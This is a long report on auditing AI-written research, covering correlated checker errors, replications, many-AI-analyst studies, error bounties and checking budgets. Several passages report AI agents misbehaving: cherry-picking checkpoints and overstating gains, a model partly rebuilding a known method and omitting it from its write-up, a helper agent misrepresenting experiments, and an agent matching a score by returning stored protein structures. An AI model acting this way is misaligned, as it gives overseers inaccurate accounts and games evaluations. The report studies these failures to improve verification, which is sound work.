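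| Execution | Mistakes in working out what the code does | Faulty data, tests or metrics |
| Human expert | Misconceptions common to language models | Difficult concepts, conventions of the field |

Using a different model from the author's is worthwhile, but a model from a different company won't necessarily make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

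When the paper or task description leaves out a fact needed to detect an error, checkers need that information, and adding more of them won't help. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested, for example, found far more errors once it had the code and logs. Dong took 32 errors that auditors had overlooked and added a missing rule to the problem descriptions. The auditor then correctly diagnosed nine of the errors. It had diagnosed none before, and it diagnosed none when Dong added irrelevant text of the same length instead. The nine came from only five problems, so this evidence is weak.

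A new instruction can also make the checker look at different evidence. Telling GPT-5.6 Terra to find what the visible tests did not cover raised its recall from 30.0% to 60.9%, but false alarms also rose from 16.0% to 36.7%.

Dong compared two different methods of checking data tables. Of 140 faulty tables, the rule-based validator missed 48 and the AI auditor missed 75. If their misses had been independent, about 26 tables would have got past both checkers, and 28 did. The correlation was only 0.07, far lower than between most pairs of strong models, although the tasks are different. Even so, both checkers missed every table with shuffled targets.

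Running code on known inputs shows its output without relying on a model to predict it. The hidden tests exposed every faulty function that Dong's auditors had to find by reading. But someone still has to supply the correct answers, and if the author's model writes the tests, they can contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

People seem to share fewer errors with one another than language models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. That comparison favours people, because the annotators' majority view defined the "correct" answers, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.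 People working separately can also make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did, although other human teams have reached different conclusions from the same data.

### Measuring the correlation with planted errors

An auditor can estimate the correlation between two checkers in four steps:

1. Plant errors of several types in copies of papers that experts have already checked, and keep some copies unaltered.
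2. Run the checkers separately, so that neither sees the other's findings.
3. Count the planted errors that each checker misses and the ones that both miss.
4. Compare the flags on the unaltered copies in the same way, since false alarms can also overlap.

If checker A misses a share a of the errors, checker B misses a share b, and both miss a share q, then

ρ = (q − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Suppose two checkers review 100 planted errors. Each misses 30, and 20 of the 30 are the same errors. If their misses were independent, they would have about nine in common, so the correlation between their misses is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.52.

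Small tests give unreliable estimates of correlation. The statistic that Nogueira and colleagues use to test for independence equals ρ√(T − 1), where T is the number of test items, and it has to reach about 2 to be significant. With 100 planted errors, a measured correlation of 0.2 is just distinguishable from zero, but with 25 it would have to be about 0.4.

The results should also be broken down by type of error, because two checkers' misses will correlate if some types are harder to catch than others. Suppose both checkers miss 10% of misreported numbers and 50% of leakage errors, independently within each type. If the two types are equally common, each checker misses 30% of errors overall and 13% get past both, which gives a correlation of 0.19. The 13% figure correctly predicts how many errors will get past both checkers in a similar mix of papers, and the breakdown shows that leakage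 needs a better check. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses a related problem by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match anyway.

To test whether a checker shares the research agent's blind spots, an auditor needs errors that the agent made on its own and that were found by something other than a similar model, such as hidden tests, a re-run or an expert. Planted errors can't test this, because the agent didn't make them.

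## Repeating the study with independent or opposed analysts

A second team that repeats a study can expose faults that re-running the original code would reproduce, because the team makes its own choices. An auditor who reads the paper and its code starts from the original team's choices.

### Three designs

In an independent replication, one new team works from the paper's description and tests the claim with its own code and sometimes new data. In a many-analyst study, several teams separately analyze the same data to answer the same question. In an adversarial replication, a team earns a reward for refuting the claim.

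| Design | Good for | What the second team sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | One important claim with a clear method | The question, method and data, but no results or code | A failure may be the new team's own mistake |
| Many analysts | Data that experts could reasonably analyse in several ways | The question and data | Every team inherits the same faults in the data |
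| Adversarial replication | A claim that many people will rely on | Everything, including code, logs and failed runs | A motivated team can make sound work look bad |

Most machine learning claims use an agreed metric on a fixed test set, so one independent replication is usually the best start. Using many analysts is more helpful for survey data or medical records, where analysts have to decide which cases to exclude and which factors to adjust for. An adversarial team is the best choice when the code may exploit its evaluator, because a team that writes new code from the description would never see the exploit.

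### Setting up a replication

Suppose an agent's paper claims that its image classifier beats a baseline by 1.5 percentage points. An independent replication could go as follows.

1. Write the claim as one measurable quantity, such as the gain in accuracy on a named test set when both methods get equal tuning.
2. Ask someone outside the second team to prepare the description and data, with all results blanked out. A team that knows the target could keep "fixing" its code until it reaches 1.5 and then stop.
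3. Fix the analysis, the number of runs and the rule for success, and have an outside expert review the plan.
4. Try the new set-up on a result that is already well established, to check that the team can find a real effect.
5. Store the final code and result before anyone reveals the original number.
6. If the results differ, exchange code and look for the cause.

An adversarial team skips the blanking in step 2, but it also needs a rule set in advance. For example, the claim could count as broken if the gain falls below 0.5 points after a change that a neutral referee accepts as reasonable.

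Whether a replication succeeds can depend on the rule used to judge it. Suppose the replication finds a gain of 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.0. It succeeds if the rule requires a significant gain in the same direction, but fails if the rule requires the interval to contain the original estimate of 1.5 points. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 such rules to one large set of replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from requiring the new interval to contain the original effect, and the highest came from pooling the old and new evidence, which counts the original positive result towards success.

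The number of runs or participants determines a replication's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of the claimed size. When power is low, a failed replication is little evidence against the claim. The replications that Tyner and colleagues collected had a median power of 99.6%, and other researchers reviewed each plan beforehand.

### What large human projects found

In the best-known many-analyst study, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that, given the same data, 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Results also varied widely when 70 teams analysed one brain-imaging dataset in 2020, and when 73 teams studied one question about immigration policy in 2022. Bertran and colleagues attribute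 these differences mainly to the combined effect of reasonable decisions, not to errors or lack of expertise.

Each of those studies covered a single dataset. Three projects published in *Nature* in April 2026 covered many more claims from the social sciences. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues re-ran the original analyses and then varied them in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts reanalysed the original data for each study. Tyner and colleagues tested claims on data the original researchers had not used.

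| What the second team did | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ran the original analysis | 110 articles | More than 85% of claims reproduced |
| Varied the original analysis | The same 110 articles | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction |
| Designed a new analysis of the same data | One claim from each of 100 studies | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
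| Tested the claim on other data | 274 claims from 164 papers | 49% of papers replicated, by significance and direction |

The samples differ, so the rates are only roughly comparable, and the effect sizes are more revealing. When Brodeur and colleagues reproduced estimates from the original data, the median effect was 99% of the published one. In the replications by Tyner and colleagues, the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some shrinkage was inevitable because they chose only positive results, which are more likely to have benefited from luck. Still, a finding that holds up in every reanalysis of the original data can shrink by more than half when tested on new data.

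Analysts can also agree on a conclusion while their estimates differ widely. In the project with 100 studies, 34% of reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. Only 2% reported an effect in the opposite direction, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive.

Brodeur and colleagues found that more experienced teams reported lower robustness, so confirmation by inexperienced analysts is weaker evidence that a finding is robust than confirmation by experienced ones.

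### How to read a disagreement

A failed replication does not by itself refute a claim. Tyner and colleagues point out that a replication can fail because of chance, a mistake by the new team or an unnoticed difference between the studies. A successful replication does not prove the claim either, since both studies may use the same faulty measure.

The way to find the cause is to exchange code and change one decision at a time. Suppose team A finds that a tutoring programme raised test scores by 8%, and team B finds 3%. When team B adopts team A's rule for removing outliers, its estimate rises to 7%, so that rule explains most of the gap. What this means depends on the original description:

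- If the description gave a rule and one team ignored it, that team made an error.
- If it said only "we removed outliers", it was too vague to determine the result.
- If both rules are standard and nothing in the question favours either, the choice is legitimate, and an honest summary gives both estimates.

Some differences between analyses are easy to settle. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) gave six language models the same data and task, and some of the models left out files or read the years differently. An auditor can usually tell which analysis was right by checking the data.

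A vague question is harder to repair, because someone has to decide what the claim was about. Tyner and colleagues give the example of repeating a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama. The new team could use Obama again, or the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice would test a slightly different claim.

Counting how many teams reached each conclusion does not resolve their disagreement. 20 of 29 teams found bias, but that doesn't make bias 69% likely, because all the teams analysed the same data and many may have made the same choice by convention.

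### Many AI analysts on one dataset

A study with dozens of human teams takes months or years to organise. Bertran and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents and ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI coding tools, and a long-running survey of American voters. They fixed the quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely because they measured different things. The agents still chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

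An AI auditor read each run's full transcript and accepted 3,303 runs. Even among these, estimates from the voter survey ranged from negative to positive.

The researchers also varied the instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, told others that it was plausible, and instructed others to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instructions to search for support than under the most sceptical instructions, depending on the dataset. Only calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference.

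The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the most aggressive instructions and 23% with neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, so a person who wants a particular answer can still get it from analyses that each pass review. Bertran and colleagues therefore want authors to publish their exact prompts along with the code and data. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the four analyst models, and it rejected only 18% of Sonnet's runs, against 26% to 48% for the other models. Sonnet may have produced better analyses, or the auditor may have accepted choices it tends to make itself.

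An auditor can test a claim by steering two groups of agents in opposite directions, telling one to support the claim and the other to refute it, then keeping only the analyses that pass review. If both groups reach similar estimates, the claim doesn't depend much on the choices they explored. If the estimates differ, the paper should report their range.

AI analysts can also test whether a paper describes its method precisely enough. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, which suggests the details missing from the specification mattered little.

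Judging whole runs can miss a bad decision that recurs across them. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) argues for also judging each analytic choice across all the runs in which it appears. A fixed list of choices is not enough, since about a third of the 1,120 items recovered in Bertran and colleagues' study did not fit their list.

### Why many copies of one model are not many analysts

Running one model a thousand times shows precisely how that model tends to analyze the data. The runs differ through random sampling but share the same training, so none will include an option that the model never uses. If the runs' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the thousand runs provide about as much information as two independent analysts, according to the formula for correlated judges.

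The spread of results can therefore mislead. A narrow spread may only mean that the model always follows the same convention, and a wide one may come from careless mistakes that no expert would make. Bertran and colleagues accept that their agents may share blind spots and overlook considerations that specialists would raise. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends using models from at least two providers, which helps, but models from different companies also share many errors. At least one human analyst should therefore work on any important claim.

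A model trained on a study's published results isn't independent either. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. Blanking out the results in a paper doesn't help if the full paper was in the model's training data. An auditor should prefer models trained before the paper appeared and check the trace for signs that the agent identified the study.

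### Human and AI teams in the replication games

The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, holds one-day events called replication games. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 288 researchers at seven of these events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results with the original code, look for errors and propose two further tests of the finding. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT freely, and others were AI-led, meaning that people could not read the paper, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

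| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The 37% figure is out of date because the teams used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the newer agents Claude Code and Codex can reproduce a large share of social science findings.

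The row on major errors covers errors that could affect a paper's claims. People who could use ChatGPT found fewer than half as many of these as people who couldn't. The experiment does not establish why, and nobody has repeated it with current agents. Until someone does, it would be sensible to have people search for errors on their own before they see an AI's findings.

The games mostly tested re-execution and error hunting. Replication with new data also requires finding that data. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) reports that agents struggled with this step, though they could design and run the computational experiments.

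### Paying people to find errors

Participants in the games became co-authors regardless of how well they did. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues note that this gave teams less reason to break the rules, but perhaps also less reason to work hard. An error bounty, which pays for each confirmed error, gives reviewers more reason to work hard but also more reason to break the rules. ERROR, a programme that researchers at the University of Bern launched in 2024, pays reviewers a fee for checking an influential paper and a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are.

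If the only reward is a bounty for finding errors and nobody claims it, readers can't tell whether the paper is sound or nobody looked. Paying a fee for a documented search, even one that finds nothing, gives them a record that someone looked.

AI makes a simple bounty easy to abuse, since an agent can produce hundreds of plausible flags at almost no cost. A refundable deposit discourages this. If a confirmed error pays B, a rejected flag forfeits a deposit d, and the hunter thinks the flag has a probability p of being right, submitting it is worthwhile only when

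pB > (1 − p)d, or p > d / (B + d).

With a $100 reward and no deposit, every flag is worth submitting. A $25 deposit raises the chance of being upheld that a flag needs to be worth submitting to 20%, and a $100 deposit raises it to 50%. A high deposit also discourages honest hunters from reporting subtle errors they are unsure about, so the amount should depend on how much time the referees have.

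The bounty should be paid once for each underlying fault, however many numbers it affects. Someone with no stake in the outcome must also judge the claims. *Replication Games*, a retrospective on a forum, warns that the wrong incentives could lead replicators to "break" a high-profile paper with an unnecessarily hostile analysis instead of testing it fairly. Requiring bounty hunters to show how much the main result changes would filter out many such attacks.

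### Tests against an answer held back from the agent

Before relying on an AI team to repeat research, an auditor needs to know how well the team works when it can't look up the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the input to a tabular-data model no longer resembles the data the model was meant for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing time for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

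They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had handled the engineering well, and its first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but it abandoned those hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. On the second question, it ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

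An AI replication team could make the same mistake and report that a real effect does not exist. Its negative result deserves little weight without a positive control. A second AI reviewer may not prevent the problem. In this experiment, AI reviewers raised many of the human reviewers' objections, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already committed to their own approaches, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. The study also covered only two questions, though a repeat of the second with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems. The results on honesty were better. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that the main agent had misrepresented its experiments, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a helper agent had done so.

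The research group Epoch AI used a numerical target instead of human grades in InnovationEval, a test in which agents had to invent a training method for language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the agents' methods with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

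GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both write-ups suggested much larger gains. The agents had picked the best of many nearly identical runs, which Fable 5 described as doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both write-ups also described the methods at length without making clear that they had little effect or came from earlier work.

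Owen and Bye could compare the agents' gains with those of the human method, but the comparison could not show how the agents had obtained their gains. An auditor who uses a withheld answer should therefore still ask for the full trace.

A withheld answer also stops being useful once models have trained on it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It also searched the starting code for the name, but its write-up never mentioned the method. Neither model fully matched the human result.

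## What checking costs and how to spend a fixed budget

Nobody can afford to replicate every paper, so an auditor has to choose which papers get which checks. The choice depends on what each check costs, which errors it finds and how much is at stake if the paper is wrong.

### The price of a paper and the price of a check

The cost of an AI-written paper varies more than a thousandfold. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) reports about $0.31 per manuscript for a bioinformatics agent. Lu and colleagues report that the early version of The AI Scientist, which ran on 2024 models, cost $10 to $15 a paper. FARS cost about $1,120 a paper, including GPU cluster use.

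Spending more doesn't guarantee a better paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* lists a cost of $200 for 39 papers by Claude Code and $186,000 for FARS. Yet an AI reviewer scored Claude Code's papers slightly higher on average (5.45 out of 10, against 5.06 for FARS). The $200 looks like a subscription fee, so it may not include the cost of the computers that ran the experiments.

Looking up references in a database or running statcheck costs almost nothing. Other checks cost more, and several recent studies recorded how much. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared the cost of having an AI judge or an expert check individual facts in AI-written conclusions. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes an agent that re-runs the code of social science papers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents reanalysed ten published studies in economics, finance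 and information systems to see whether other defensible choices would change the results. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues had agents rebuild AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them. *PaperBench* (2025) used a language model to grade agents' replications of machine learning papers.

| Check | Date | Cost | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, AI judge | June 2026 | $0.003 | 2 seconds | *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* |
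| One fact, expert | June 2026 | $4.30 | 6 minutes | *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* |
| AI review of a paper | November 2026 | $0.33–$2.41 | 1–24 minutes | Zubeldia and colleagues |
| Re-execution by an agent | March 2026 | $1.93 | 15 minutes in one case | *PaperRepro* |
| Reanalysis of the data by agents | November 2026 | $28–$96 | 2–5 hours | *When AI Analysts Disagree* |
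| Rebuilding a tool from its paper | October 2026 | $13–$31 per attempt | Up to 12 hours | Muthupandiyan and colleagues |
| Grading one replication, AI judge | April 2025 | $66 | Not reported | *PaperBench* |

Some of these prices are low because the check is weak. The agent in *PaperRepro*, which used the old model GPT-4o, gave the correct reproducibility grade to only 45% of 112 papers. On Muthupandiyan and colleagues' hardest task, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original tool's score by returning stored copies of known protein structures, so someone had to audit the replication too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares several AI reviewers, two of which cost about $0.50 a review. The cheapest reviewer truncated papers to save money and could not reliably detect errors.

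Paying a little more for an AI review can be worthwhile. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, switching from a one-sentence prompt to detailed instructions raised Claude Code's cost from $0.33 to $1.73 per paper and roughly doubled the share of planted errors it found. Each altered paper contained about four errors, so Claude Code found about 1.3 more per paper for the extra $1.40.

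Whether a check is cheap also depends on what it is checking. A useful measure is

checking ratio = cost of checking / cost of producing.

The table applies it to papers at the three production costs above. The expert price is based on an assumed eight hours at $100 an hour.

| Check | $0.31 paper | $15 paper | $1,120 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI review, $2.41 | 7.8 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Reanalysis by agents, $56 (the median) | 181 | 3.7 | 0.05 |
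| Expert, $800 | 2,600 | 53 | 0.71 |

A day of expert review adds less than 2% to a human-written study that takes six months and costs $50,000, but it costs 53 times as much as a $15 AI-generated paper.

### Why some checks stay expensive

Re-running an experiment means paying for its computing time again. *MatHarness* (2026) describes a research agent for materials science whose simulations took about 970 GPU-hours. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on AI-written formal proofs, values an hour on an H100 GPU at $6.88, and at that price repeating the simulations would cost about $6,700. All the MatHarness agent's model calls together cost at most a few tens of dollars, and its most expensive single audit call cost about $0.006.

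An auditor usually doesn't have to repeat every run. If the agent made n similar runs and the auditor repeats s of them, the checking ratio for computing time is s/n. The agent in the invented run record completed 12 runs, so repeating the reported run with its original seed and four new seeds would take about 42% as much computing time (5/12). When a study trained one large model once, a single rerun takes as much computing time as the original. Chen and colleagues list long-running experiments among the reasons many claims in their audit remained unverifiable.

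Most machine learning papers with modest experiments take much less computing to rebuild. The agents in *Scientist World* (2026) rebuilt 1,000 AI papers using a median of 0.4 GPU-hours per paper and a mean of 2.3, because a few papers needed far more. The selection favoured papers that needed little computing, and only about one in six new papers passed the screening for quality and feasibility, so the median is a poor guide to the field as a whole.

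Expert time is harder to get than computing time. For the FARS papers, Tang and colleagues selected 88 reviewers from 583 volunteers, and 55 of the 88 submitted at least one review. They reviewed 140 papers in about three weeks, while FARS had written all 166 in 17 days. Journals also struggle to find reviewers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites industry data in which the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled.

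Judging what the checkers flag also costs money. Zubeldia and colleagues spent $352 on AI reviews of astrophysics papers and another $167 on AI judges, which decided whether the reviews had found the planted errors and whether flags on unaltered papers were false. Judging costs more when a checker raises many false alarms. With a 471-word prompt, 17% to 27% of single models' flags on unaltered astrophysics papers were wrong, compared with 3% to 6% with the full instructions. Saving money on the prompt isn't worthwhile here, since even the one-sentence prompt was only about ten cents a paper cheaper than the full one.

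### Formal proof

Mathematics is different because a computer can completely check a proof written in a formal language. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. Ding and colleagues call this kind of verifier sound and deterministic. A reader can run it without trusting the author or the AI model that wrote the proof.

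Most of the cost is in producing the formal proof. In *AIProver*'s comparison, each system that ran its own proof-writing model used two H100 GPUs reserved for three days, which comes to $991. That is $0.32 for each of 3,084 attempts, excluding calls to other models. Failed attempts cost money too, but nobody has to read them, because the proof assistant rejects them automatically.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, for example by requiring a number to be both below 2 and above 5. Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about such a number, because none exists. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much quicker than reading the proof, but it takes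 someone who knows the subject.

Software has the same weakness. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement, so the specification has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Tests take less work than proofs but cover only the cases someone chose, as in the table-reordering task, where the scoring program accepted scrambled data.

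Most empirical claims have no equivalent of a proof checker. A proof could show that a program calculates accuracy correctly, but not that the test images have the right labels. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* contrasts proofs with predictions of what a protein does, which researchers can confirm only by making the protein and testing it in a living system.

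### Where scientists say the bottleneck is

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (September 2026). On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Checking AI outputs uses up some of the time that AI saves. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

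The later stages in the survey include physical experiments and data collection, so the 44% doesn't measure a shortage of auditors. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and they estimated their own time. Usage records show a similar pattern. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task needed more expertise, so the people best able to check AI output are also those whose time is hardest to replace.

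### A worked budget

Suppose a conference receives 200 AI-written papers, of which 60 (30%) are bad, meaning that their main claim is false or unsupported. All the figures in this example are assumptions, although 30% is close to the 28% of reviewed FARS papers in which at least one reviewer reported an integrity problem.

The conference first runs text checks on references and statistics, at $1 a paper. These catch 12 bad papers and raise no false alarms. An AI auditor then examines the other 188 papers, along with their code and logs, at $10 a paper. It flags 14 good papers and 24 of the 48 remaining bad ones. Experts review the 38 flagged papers at $800 each and judge them all correctly.

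| Step | Papers | Cost per paper | Total cost | Bad papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text checks | 200 | $1 | $200 | 12 |
| AI audit | 188 | $10 | $1,880 | None yet |
| Expert judgment | 38 | $800 | $30,400 | 24 |
| Total | | | $32,480 | 36 |

Expert time makes up 94% of the cost. The conference accepts 164 papers, and 24 of them (15%) are still bad.

The $800 may be too high. The cost of expert fact-checking implies a rate of $43 an hour, and human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours on the interpretability projects. At that rate and time, a judgment would cost about $95. The total would fall to $5,690, but experts would still account for 63% of it.

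The experts don't catch any bad papers that the AI auditor missed. If the conference rejected every flagged paper, it would spend $2,080 and remove the same 36 bad papers. The other $30,400 saves 14 good papers from rejection, at about $2,170 each. That may be worth paying to protect a researcher's career or an important result, but it is hard to justify for a paper that an agent can write again for $15. A cheaper approach is to send each flag to the paper's author with the evidence for it, and pay an expert only if the author disputes it with evidence of their own.

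### Getting more from the same money

Running the cheap checks first saves money because later checks have fewer papers to cover. Suppose the conference ran the AI audit before the text checks, and the audit flagged half of the 60 bad papers and the same 14 good ones. Experts would have to judge 44 papers, including six that a $1 check could have rejected. The total cost would rise to $37,356, and the conference would accept the same papers.

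The cheapest check should not always come first. If the checks find errors independently, the best order is from the lowest to the highest value of

cost per paper / share of papers rejected.

A $5 check that correctly rejects 20% of papers costs $25 per correct rejection, while a $1 check that correctly rejects 2% costs $50, so the $5 check should come first. The cost of a check has to include judging whether its flags are correct. In the example, the text checks cost about $17 per bad paper rejected, and the AI audit costs $1,345 including expert judgments. *MatHarness* applies the same principle during research by using a cheap model to check every step and an expensive model to examine only the flagged steps.

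**Random deep audits.** The experts have examined only flagged papers, so the conference doesn't know how many bad papers got through. To estimate this, it could pick 20 of the 150 unflagged papers at random and have experts examine them fully, for $16,000. On average, about three would be bad. Finding three would suggest that 15% of the unflagged papers are bad, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 38%. This estimate is imprecise, but examining flagged papers further couldn't provide it. The conference could narrow the range by pooling results over several years.

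Random audits also discourage careless mass production. If every paper has a 10% chance of a deep audit by experts, someone who submits one bad paper will probably avoid an audit, but someone who submits 30 has a 96% chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.9³⁰).

**Auditing by stakes.** An expert audit is worth its price when

chance that the paper is bad × harm if nobody notices > cost of the audit.

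An unflagged paper in the example has a 16% chance of being bad (24 out of 150), so an $800 audit pays off if relying on a bad paper would cost more than $5,000. A company about to spend $50,000 on a training method from one of these papers should pay for the audit, but a reader who only wants ideas for the next experiment doesn't need one. When the possible harm is very large, as with a medical treatment, an auditor should skip the screening and go straight to experts and replication.

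**Making authors supply the evidence.** *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author can organise the evidence once, sparing every reader who checks the paper from repeating the work. If code, logs and links from each number to its source halved the cost of an expert judgment to $400, the conference would save $15,200. That would justify spending up to $76 on extra work for each of the 200 papers, before counting any savings for later readers. An agent can often record this material automatically while it works.

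The conference can also refuse papers without such evidence, which makes authors responsible for missing files. It still has to check some of the evidence against outside records, because an agent that invents a result can also invent a log.

For the same reason, it makes sense to check shared material once. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an AI audit of a benchmark costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for 500 tasks. If 100 papers use the benchmark, the audit costs $2 to $4 per paper.

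### Whether cheaper AI checking closes the gap

AI audits are already so cheap that lowering their price would hardly matter. In the worked example, free audits would save the conference only 6%. Halving the number of false alarms from 14 to 7 would save much more, $5,600, so the conference could pay up to about $40 per audit for a checker that did this and still come out ahead.

A checker that finds more errors can increase the total cost. If the AI auditor caught 36 of the 48 bad papers instead of 24, with the same 14 false alarms, experts would have to judge 50 papers and the total would rise to $42,080. The extra cost would still be worthwhile, because the share of bad papers among those accepted would fall from 15% to 8%.

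Growth in the number of papers works against these improvements. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if researchers write k times as many papers and reviewer capacity stays the same, the checking budget per paper falls to about 1/k of what it was. The number of expert judgments per paper can fall even faster. If the conference received 2,000 papers with the same share of bad ones and still had $32,480, text checks and AI audits would use up $20,800, leaving enough for 14 expert judgments across 380 flagged papers. A tenfold increase in papers would therefore cut expert judgments per paper by a factor of 27.

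Achim argues that making papers easier to produce also makes it harder to direct experts to the right ones. In Achim's economic model, researchers know how good their work is, but an editor sees only its scope. Ambitious projects used to be hard to imitate, so the editor could infer something about their quality from their scope. As imitation gets easier, the editor has to demand broader projects to tell researchers apart, and these take longer to review. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and can fall, and reviewers volunteer less time because each hour achieves less. This doesn't happen if the editor can observe quality directly. Achim did not fit this theoretical model to data, but it suggests that better early screening is valuable even if expert review still takes a lot of time. Submission fees that depend on a project's scope can also help in the model.

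The most promising way to save money is to reduce the time it takes to judge a flag. If the AI auditor pointed to the exact line of code or log entry that contradicted the paper, an expert might judge the flag in one hour instead of eight. At $100 a judgment, the conference would pay $5,880 in total instead of $32,480, though it would still accept the 24 bad papers that the auditor never flagged.
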